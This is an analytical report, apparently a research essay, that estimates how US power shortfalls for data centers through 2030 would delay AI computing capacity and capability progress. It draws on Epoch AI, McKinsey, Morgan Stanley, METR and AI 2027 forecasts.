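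The large case is pessimistic but not absurd. Supply would fail to speed up, and data centers would get about 12 GW a year through 2028, slightly less than the 13.6 GW of capacity that Goldman Sachs expects them to add in 2026. But Goldman expects them to add 36 GW in 2027, after allowing for delays and cancellations, which makes the large case look less likely than the other two.

### Which assumptions matter most

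Changing one assumption at a time in the middle case gives these results for 2030.

| Assumption changed | Lower shortfall | Higher shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers want 68 or 150 GW | None | 52 GW |
| Developers complete 20% or 15% of grid projects | 9 GW | 35 GW |
| On-site plants supply 65 or 40 GW | 9 GW | 34 GW |
| Other customers add 25 or 70 GW | None | 42 GW |
| The grid has 40 GW of spare capacity instead of 15 GW | None | – |

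Before the allowance for local delays, data center demand accounts for about three-fifths of the difference between the small and large cases in 2030, and project completion and on-site supply account for about a fifth each. If grid-connected data centers drew only 70% of their capacity at peak hours, the shortfall in the middle case would fall from 22 GW to about 2 GW.

McKinsey estimates a national shortfall of 30 to 55 GW, but the result depends heavily on what is counted. McKinsey adds 40 GW of spare capacity to 100 GW of committed plants, subtracts 50 to 75 GW of retirements, and compares the total with 120 GW of new demand. That 120 GW matches its forecast for data centers alone, so the estimate appears to omit growth in other customers' demand. It also has no separate entry for on-site plants. Including 51 GW of other growth and 40 to 65 GW of on-site supply would change the shortfall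 to 16 to 66 GW.

### Where the estimates agree

Optimists and pessimists agree that how quickly data centers can be connected matters more than how much electricity the country can produce in a year. Average US demand is only about 60% of its peak, according to Wilson and colleagues, so annual energy is not the limit. CSIS sees almost no spare capacity and Epoch expects enough power, but both find that developers will pay extra to avoid a long wait.

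Power is also tighter in the years to 2028 than in 2030. In the middle case, data centers lack 24% of the additional power they want in 2028 and 18% in 2030, because much of the on-site and flexible capacity arrives in 2029 and 2030. According to Morgan Stanley, developers also expect this shortage and are most worried about 2027 and 2028.

A data center can be left without power because of its location, even if the national total is sufficient. CSIS expects nine states to have 70% of US data center capacity in 2030, with Virginia and Texas accounting for 34%. Goldman Sachs sees elevated reliability risks in the Mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest, where utilities may have to turn data centers away, but only slight tightening in Texas and Georgia. It made that forecast in May, before Texas paused new connections.

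Power lines could move some of the surplus, but the US builds few of them. Wilson and colleagues note that the country completed 888 miles of new high-voltage line in 2024, while a Department of Energy study found a need for about 5,000 miles a year. Local opposition has made it harder to move the data centers instead. McKinsey counts 4 GW of projects delayed by community action in the first quarter of 2026. Lichtenberg reports Morgan Stanley's finding that opposition rises faster than a project's size, so the gigawatt campuses that frontier developers want may be the hardest to relocate.

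## How many months a power shortfall would delay computing capacity

The same shortfall in gigawatts can cause a delay of weeks or years, depending on how fast capacity grows and whether growth recovers afterwards. In the middle of the three shortfall cases, US data centers would get the power their operators want about 8 to 11 months late. The delay in compute would be shorter, about 4 to 10 months, because chips keep getting more efficient.

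### A one-time shortfall

Suppose developers want a certain amount of power by some date and get less, but capacity then grows at its old rate. The delay is the time it takes the smaller amount to grow to the larger one:

delay in years = ln(wanted ÷ available) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If capacity doubles every year and the country has 50 GW instead of 60 GW, the delay is ln(60/50) ÷ ln(2), or 0.26 years, which is about 3 months. If it has only 30 GW, capacity must double once to catch up, which takes 12 months. The table gives the delay for other growth rates. These numbers are illustrative.

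| Available instead of 60 GW | Growth of 1.4-fold a year | Growth of 2-fold a year | Growth of 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 7 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 40 GW | 14 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 30 GW | 25 months | 12 months | 8 months |

Faster growth shortens the delay because the missing capacity takes fewer months to build. The last column applies to compute if power doubles every year and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, because compute then grows 2.8-fold a year (2 × 1.4).

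### A limit that lasts

The formula fails if supply can't return to its old growth rate. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that developers want 30 GW in 2026 and twice as much each year after that, while utilities and on-site plants can add only 25 GW a year.

| Power wanted | Year wanted | Delay in power | Delay in the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GW | 2027 | 2 months | 1 month |
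| 120 GW | 2028 | 19 months | 8 months |
| 240 GW | 2029 | 5.4 years | 18 months |

Power supply barely falls behind demand in the first year. By 2029, developers want another 120 GW in a single year, almost five times what the country can add, and the delay grows quickly. Even if a forecast of a few months' delay in 2027 is right, the delay could be much longer by 2030.

The numbers in the last column are much lower because they use Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy efficient each year. At that rate, a data center with fixed power could do almost twice as much computing after two years and nearly four times as much after four, but only if its owner buys new chips. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that the research firm BNEF sees replacing old chips in existing data centers as a way to bridge part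 of the gap, though it would add to already huge spending.

Morgan Stanley expects customers to favor Nvidia's processors over less efficient custom chips when power is short, according to 李 (Li) in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This would recover some of the computing capacity lost to the shortfall without adding any power.

### Epoch AI's case for months

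Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power bottlenecks would probably add "months — but not years" to the time it takes to build data centers. Its main reason is that chips cost ten times as much as power, so a company that can afford the chips can also pay extra to get electricity sooner. For example, a new solar farm might wait five to seven years for a grid connection, but Epoch thinks a data center with its own solar power and flexible demand could cut the wait to two years.

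Epoch did not calculate the number of months. Its cost argument shows that AI companies will outbid other buyers for turbines, engines and grid connections, which makes long delays for AI less likely. It doesn't show that manufacturers can produce enough for everyone by a given date, and higher prices do little to speed up a permit or a pipeline. The claim is also about build-out times. If every data center took six months longer to build, the whole country would be six months behind, but the delay would keep growing if the number of data centers that could open each year were limited, as in the example above.

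### Chips that companies cannot plug in

Critics of this view point out that a lack of power is already keeping chips out of use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar. He blamed a lack of power and of "warm shells", buildings that are ready for chips. Fortune (2025) reported that data centers in Santa Clara, California, Nvidia's home city, stood empty for lack of grid power. In October 2026, Bryant quoted Morgan Stanley analysts who see "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". These sources are informed, and Nadella had little reason to say publicly that his company's expensive chips were idle.

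The blogger Zitron (2026) goes much further in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, arguing that most of the GPUs companies have bought are uninstalled and will take years to install. His main evidence is that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of data center capacity is built around AI chips, although the company says it has been adding about a gigawatt a quarter. But that figure does not show how many chips Microsoft has in warehouses. Zitron also could not confirm that his count of 2.2 million Microsoft chips included those reserved for OpenAI. Epoch AI counts 20.4 GW at 99 sites, which is hard to reconcile with most of the world's AI chips being in storage.

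Some chips would be idle even with plenty of power, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. If installation took three to six months, only 12 to 16 million were running. When the world's stock of computing power triples every year, about a quarter of it is less than three months old.

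Even a large stock of idle chips can mean a delay of months, as long as companies keep installing chips at a faster and faster rate. By the delay formula, if the stock of AI chips was tripling every year, working capacity would be less than eight months behind sales with half of all chips unplugged, and 15 months behind with three-quarters unplugged.

Power could also be short without leaving chips idle. Amazon usually buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, according to Bryant, so chips for a site without power may never appear in its inventory. 卜 (Bu) reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* that AI companies hold almost $350 billion of assets not yet in use, but that total probably includes unfinished buildings as well as chips.

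### Planned and actual opening dates

Records of individual sites give a better idea of typical delays. The New Jersey and New Mexico schedules in the table come mostly from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). The Abilene target comes from The Information, and the Shackelford dates come from Tom's Hardware, which cites satellite analysis by the firm SynMax.

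| Site | Original plan | Result or later estimate | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 50 MW by September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months | Late suppliers, slow installation |
| Stargate, Abilene | 1.2 GW by mid-2026 | About 1.15 GW in November 2026 | About 5 months | Not given |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1.4 GW in late 2026 | 2027 | Up to a year | Slow construction |
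| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | First operation in late 2026 | Spring 2027 or later | 6 months or more | Gas permits and pipeline |

SynMax estimated the Shackelford delay, and the companies involved deny being late. Epoch AI estimates that most of Abilene's capacity opened between April and November 2026, so a site can look far behind schedule shortly before several buildings open.

Forecasts of delays change quickly too. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues pushed back the forecast date for Project Jupiter's first power from 2027 to 2029, but Holbrook and colleagues later expected gas to arrive in spring 2027.

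Power is the main cause at only one of the four sites. Oracle's 1.3 GW project in Wisconsin is another clear case of a delay caused by power. Approval of its transmission line had to start again, and Li reports that the site may not have full power until October 2028 at the earliest, or spring 2029 in a bad case. Transmission lines and pipelines seem to cause the longest delays because, unlike a late supplier, a regulator can send the whole project back to an earlier stage.

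Data center delays are common across the industry. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 to be late or never open. If each late project opened a year behind schedule, the average delay across all projects would be about 4 to 6 months, counting delays from all causes.

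Knuhtsen and colleagues think even this is too pessimistic. They argue that Sightline relies on announcements, many from inexperienced developers who had no permits, equipment or grid connection. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells that forecast, but they check it against satellite images and local filings.

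In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted more than 24 GW of capacity planned for 2027 at just 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction. That is almost as much as the 25 GW that one skeptical investor expected from the whole industry that year. Announced opening dates are often wrong, but the total capacity that opens in a year is much easier to predict.

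### What protects frontier developers

A national shortage would affect some users of compute more than others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the combined share was probably still under half. Other companies used the rest for purposes such as recommending posts and advertisements, generating images and running smaller models.

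Suppose a shortage removes a fifth of the compute that all users want. If frontier developers hold a quarter of the total and outbid everyone else, they lose nothing and the others lose 27%. Anthropic similarly gained compute without waiting for a new power plant when it agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Because xAI is also a frontier developer, the deal did not give frontier developers as a group any more compute.

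This protection will weaken as frontier developers use a larger share of all compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold. In Epoch's example, two companies with a combined 20% share that keep growing a third faster than the world would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. If frontier developers held half of all compute in the earlier example, they could avoid a shortfall only if other users gave up 40% of the compute they want, which would require a much higher price. By 2030 the largest developers may therefore be unable to avoid a national shortage by outbidding others.

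#### Building abroad

US companies can also put data centers in other countries. Li reports that Morgan Stanley has lowered its forecast of the US share of world compute from 60% to 55%. If world demand stayed the same, this would move a twelfth of US demand abroad, or about 8 GW of a planned 94 GW. Slow approvals in Europe and the risk of conflict in the Middle East limit how much more could move. Capacity abroad reduces the delay for a US developer's models but doesn't add computing capacity inside the US.

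#### Training one model at many sites

A developer that can't find several gigawatts in one place can divide a training run among smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a 10 GW run split among 23 sites in the eastern US, each next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber-optic network would connect them.

1. Every site receives a share of the training data in proportion to its computing power. It takes about five seconds to calculate how the model should change.
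2. The sites exchange and combine their results over the network. This takes about 0.22 seconds, mostly because the results for such a large model contain so much data.
3. Every site updates its copy of the model in the same way and starts on the next batch.

Exchanging data between data centers would add less than 5% to the time each training step takes, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The network would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Nvidia has trained a model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Google has split a training run among nearby buildings.

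However, the spare capacity in Epoch's example is unavailable when the grid is most strained. The largest of the 23 plants, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs mainly at peak hours, when other customers need it. The data centers would have to cut their demand at those times or use their own power supply. More connections also mean more failures and more complicated software, and builders would need permits in many states. Epoch therefore expects companies to prefer large single sites for as long as they can get them.

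Even if capacity is measured by the largest single site, one late project may not delay growth much. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have the equivalent of 3.5 million H100 chips in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million in January 2028. If either site were a year late, the other would still have at least 3.5 million by January 2028. The company planning to use the late site would have to wait or rent elsewhere.

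### When chips or money run out first

Computing capacity grows only as fast as its scarcest input allows. In the middle case, data center demand grows by 120 GW by 2030, but power is available for only 98 GW of that. If chipmakers supplied chips for only 100 GW, more electricity would add at most 2 GW, and the power shortage would delay capacity by about a month. If they supplied chips for only 90 GW, the power shortage would cause no delay. Limited funding would reduce the delay from the power shortage in the same way.

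Chips could well become the limit. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* (2026), the AI policy expert Lennart Heim says memory is scarce, memory makers lack factory space, and the few companies able to build such factories are fully booked. The chipmaker TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but it avoids building factories without committed customers because an underused factory could ruin the company. Ontiveros and colleagues say the shortage could move from data centers to chips as construction speeds up in 2027. For now, according to Li, the heads of Nvidia and Broadcom both say power is harder to arrange than chips or memory. Their companies sell chips, so they have a reason to blame something else, but their customers also say power is harder to arrange.

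Money has been easier to raise than many people expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. It traces almost $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips, and $15.2 billion pays for data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion but wanted 8.5% on the riskiest debt, which Broadcom did not back.

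That conclusion is weaker for the end of the decade. An article in The Information calls capital the main bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, meeting the large case's 150 GW of data center demand would cost $7.5 trillion, or $1.5 trillion a year over five years, well above the roughly $1 trillion that Moody's expects the six largest buyers to spend in 2027. Epoch AI also found in June 2026 that spending by five large technology companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations. A power shortfall of 77 GW in 2030 therefore probably overstates how much computing capacity a lack of power alone would delay, because investors might not pay for all the data centers.

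Weak demand is less likely to be the limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce it with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figures are rough, but the gap is wide enough that, for the next few years, developers would probably use any extra power they could get.

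### The delay in the three shortfall cases

The delay in power is the shortfall divided by the capacity that data centers gain each year. In the middle case, the power available to new data centers rises from 52 GW at the end of 2028 to 98 GW at the end of 2030, or 23 GW a year. A 16 GW shortfall in 2028 therefore means a delay of about 8 months. The figures for 2030 assume that growth continues at the same pace after that year.

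The delay in compute also depends on how fast chips become more efficient. The table is based on the assumptions that US AI had 15 GW at the end of 2025, that all new capacity goes to AI, and that the average chip in use becomes 40% more efficient each year. In the middle case, developers would want 83 GW at the end of 2028 but have 67 GW. They would reach the computing capacity they wanted about four months later, when they would have about 75 GW and chips about 12% more efficient, equivalent to 84 GW of chips at end-of-2028 efficiency.

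| Case | Power, 2028 | Compute, 2028 | Power, 2030 | Compute, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Middle | 8 months | 4 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| Large | 38 months | 14 months | 51 months | 14–15 months |

These estimates of the compute delay are too low if owners keep their old chips running. If owners replaced none of them, only new data centers would benefit from better efficiency, and the delay would be about 8 to 10 months in the middle case and 26 to 32 months in the large one. The actual delay would probably fall between the two sets of estimates. Owners would have the strongest reason to replace old chips in the large case, when power is scarcest, provided that they can buy new ones.

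A reasonable range for the delay to US AI as a whole is 2 to 14 months, with 4 to 10 months in the middle case. In the large case, the delay could exceed 14 months if companies were slow to replace chips, but that case would also require more money than investors may provide. Epoch's "months — but not years" holds in all but the large case, where the delay is more than a year.

Frontier developers would probably lose less than average. If their share of the loss in 2028 were half the average, and compute were growing about 1.8-fold a year, they would be about 2 months late in the middle case and 6 months late in the large one. The one-half figure is a guess, based on their ability to outbid others, build abroad and spread training over several sites. A single company could still be a year late if it depended on one new campus and could not rent a replacement.

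## How far slower computing growth would delay AI capabilities

At present, a six-month delay in computing capacity would probably delay AI capabilities by about three to five months. That could shrink to about a month if AI systems took over most AI research and could improve their own software without more chips. A power shortage that began in 2029 would hardly affect systems finished in 2028, but it could add years to the wait for systems that need several more rounds of scaling.

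### Training runs, experiments and inference

The most direct way to turn compute into better AI is a larger training run. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers also use compute to train many smaller models as experiments to find better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. A finished model also tends to do better on a hard task if it uses more inference compute to reason for longer or make several attempts.

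A company short of inference chips can limit how many customers use its best model without making the model less capable. It can also protect its next training run by cutting experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in one calculation that training uses about a tenth of a developer's research compute and experiments use the rest. A developer with that split could double its largest training run by cutting experiments by a ninth. The new model would arrive on time, but later models would have fewer algorithmic improvements to draw on.

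### A model linking compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a set success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The measure comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially.

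The model connects the two trends as follows.

1. **Capability depends on effective compute.** This is training compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A), so time horizon = F(A × C) for some function F.
2. **Algorithms improve through experiments.** Their rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is compute for experiments and β and λ are positive constants. Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so progress fades unless E keeps growing.
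3. **Algorithms settle into step with compute.** If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A approaches λ/β times that rate.
4. **Time horizon follows.** If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, and F is a power law, then:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 14. Each time horizon would also correspond to a certain amount of research compute, so a developer that gets that compute six months late would reach the horizon six months late.

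Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions, that a given percentage increase in compute always raises the time horizon by the same percentage. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of AI models. Within each family, the AI models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each AI model used its training compute. This supports the prediction, but two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest AI models.

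The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for the leveling off in their data, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

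These are illustrations of a slowdown, and some of their inputs have changed since November 2025. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons have grown about twice as fast since early 2024 as before, doubling about every 3.5 months. A milestone four years away at the old pace is two years away at the new one, so it could arrive before compute growth slows.

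The acceleration also raises doubts about the model itself. If horizons began to grow twice as fast, then either research compute did too, or something else was responsible, possibly better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

### Progress that feeds on software alone

Whitfill and colleagues assume in the main version of their model that only experiments on chips improve algorithms, so adding researchers, however many, would make no difference. The model therefore excludes a software-only feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms that make it a better researcher, without any new chips. They chose this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they accept that their forecast would hold only until such a loop began.

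Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation doesn't cover AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than human staff.

A software loop can speed up if the returns to research effort, called *r*, are above 1, meaning that doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns would slow the loop until it died out. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

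Even with high returns, the loop could run short of compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds this objection unconvincing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), however, finds that a software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. It also concludes that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start the loop, though newer systems are probably getting close.

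*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the best evidence that software progress needs growing compute. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency in a training run of 10^15 calculations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from using these two at larger scale.

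However, the experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and the study extrapolates from them to 10^23. It also leaves out improvements in data and reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation: researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work at a fixed scale instead.

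If AI can keep improving itself through software research alone, a compute shortage would still delay the point at which it can take over AI research. After that, progress would depend much less on new chips, and the seven-year delays that Whitfill and colleagues project for the 2030s would be large overestimates.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's contributors now produce about eight times as much code as before, but the overall gain in research is smaller. METR (2026) calculates that gain from code output by accounting for researchers' other work and the time they shift into coding. In the simplest version of its formula, the overall gain is 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Researchers would get twice as much done if that share were a third, and 2.8 times as much if it were half.

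Workers' own estimates show a similar gap. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people may use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before.

Experiments on how AI affects programmers' speed have become harder to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. It began a larger trial that August, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable and probably too low. Epoch AI examined published code instead. In OpenAI's public Codex repository, it found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

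In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares several estimates of the speedup. The lowest is 1.04 to 1.2 times, from METR's trial, and the highest is 4 times, from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, uses 2 times for coding. A figure near 2 is reasonable because Anthropic's staff may overestimate the benefit and METR's trial probably missed the developers who benefit most.

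Researchers who work faster with AI assistance still share a limited number of chips. With the weights that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, doubling research labor while compute stays the same raises total research input by only about 60%. AI assistance therefore makes progress less dependent on compute but so far has not come close to removing the dependence.

### A six-month compute delay

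Suppose a developer's compute is always six months behind where it would have been, while other sources of progress continue as before. The delay in capability is then:

capability delay = compute delay × share of progress that depends on compute

The second column below applies this formula. The third covers a more serious problem, in which compute growth halves and stays at the lower rate, and gives the extra time needed for what would have been two years of progress.

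| Dependence on compute | Compute six months late | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| Full (100%) | 6 months | 24 months |
| Half (50%) | 3 months | 8 months |
| Weak (20%) | 1 month | 3 months |

Estimates of past progress suggest that compute's true share of AI progress is above half. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected training compute to grow 3.5-fold a year and algorithms to add the equivalent of another 4.5-fold. Compute directly provides 45% of that combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The ranges in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give 47 to 70%, and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year would give about 40%.

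Those percentages leave out the compute that algorithmic progress depends on. If half of software progress also depends on larger experiments or larger training runs, compute's total share rises to 70–85%. Whitfill and colleagues' version with human researchers implies about 90%. A reasonable range for now is 50–90%, which gives a capability delay of three to five months in the example.

Developers' accounts are consistent with both compute and algorithms driving AI progress. OpenAI said it trained its o3 model with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. Yet Greenblatt attributed most progress in the two years to May 2025 to better algorithms, and thought that a new model trained with only GPT-4's compute would not have been much worse than o3. For AI progress to depend only weakly on computing growth, most of those algorithmic gains would have to continue without more compute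 for experiments. That is plausible mainly if AI does much of the research.

### Other reasons for compute to slow

Compute growth may slow even if power is plentiful. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho argue that investors will fund a thousandfold expansion in stages, checking the returns before each one, and that each stage will take longer than the last. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building a very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. At 2025's growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

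The slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI's spending is growing faster than the 2.2-fold a year that Edelman and Ho started from. They also expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI's newer projections. Their argument may still hold for the 2030s, when new chip factories become the main constraint. Their lead times include building power plants, so adding their delay to the delay from a power shortage would count some months twice.

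Vladimir Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of training. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he calculates that the largest training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if present trends continued. He thinks companies could not afford the 2030 system unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, compute for the largest training runs would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. The 2,000-fold increase he expects between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

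Training text may also run short. Nesov estimates that a model trained on the 2028 system could need 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can repeat text or use video, but with diminishing returns.

Funding may last longer than Nesov expected. Spread over five years, a $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and at its current growth rate it would pass $154 billion in late 2027. But that growth may not continue, and Anthropic would need most of that compute for other work. If Nesov is right about funding, a power shortage after 2029 would cause little further delay.

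Experts also disagree about how quickly slower compute growth would affect AI. Greenblatt guesses that progress would slow two or three years after compute growth does. According to a comment on Nesov's forecast, there is a lag because developers take time to learn how to use much larger systems, and because experiments with the same compute keep producing improvements for a while. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress adjusts within months, but their model leaves out the time needed to train and release a model. If Greenblatt's estimate is right, a compute shortage in 2028 would mainly affect capabilities in 2030 or 2031.

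A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that if no company has a 5 GW campus in 2028, the time horizons otherwise expected in 2029 will arrive between 2030 and 2032. Probably no company will have a campus that large in 2028, but the estimate is too pessimistic if developers can train across several sites or make further gains from reinforcement learning.

### Shortage dates and AI timelines

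*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the scenario's compute assumptions. The world's AI computing capacity is assumed to grow 2.25-fold a year, and the leading company's 3.4-fold because its share of the total increases. The scenario also assumes that AI will use 60 GW worldwide by December 2027, including 50 GW in the US.

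Dean's chip forecast was close for the first year. He expected the equivalent of 18 million H100 chips worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 20 million. But he expected them to need 15 GW, half of Epoch's estimate. If chips become 40% more efficient each year from Epoch's starting point, 50 GW at the end of 2027 would support about a fifth less computing than Dean assumed, or about four months of growth at his rate.

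The US could have roughly 50 GW for AI by then. In the middle shortfall case, data centers gain 52 GW between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. If the additions came evenly and all went to AI, total AI power would reach 50 GW in December 2027. Power alone would therefore delay the scenario by months at most.

Even in this scenario, software progress depends on compute. By late 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments. Experiments used 4% in 2024. Dean expected experiments to become a more important bottleneck as AI did more of the research.

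In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland, his co-author on *AI 2027*, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder has arrived when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By the summer, the *AI 2027* group judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

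Kokotajlo's simplest calculation starts from a twofold coding speedup. He expects the speedup minus 1 to double every five months, and an automated coder to correspond to a 20-fold speedup. Coding would reach that speedup in 21 months, in spring 2028. Starting from METR's 1.2-fold speedup instead would add another year, which is longer than the 4 to 10 months of compute delay in the middle shortfall case.

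If such systems arrive in 2028, a shortage in 2029 comes too late to delay them, because developers will have trained them in data centers that are already running or under construction. The next table shows how this changes if more scaling is necessary. It assumes that progress depends entirely on training compute, which grows fourfold a year from January 2027 and either continues at that rate or slows to twofold a year from January 2029.

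| Further compute needed | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | August 2028 | August 2028 | None |
| 100 times as much | April 2030 | August 2031 | 16 months |
| 1,000 times as much | December 2031 | December 2034 | 36 months |

The same shortage causes no delay or a three-year delay, depending on how far today's systems are from the goal. Better algorithms would shorten the delays to more distant goals, but those goals would still be delayed longer than nearer ones.

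A shortage in 2029 could still slow AI progress after an automated coder arrives. A company usually has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better software, and training takes chips and time. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in 2026 to account for this, which lowered the forecast probability of very rapid progress after coding is automated.

The group's forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, and its compute figures date from December 2025. One of its forecasters puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That leaves a 40% chance that it comes after 2029, in which case a shortage starting in 2029 could delay it.
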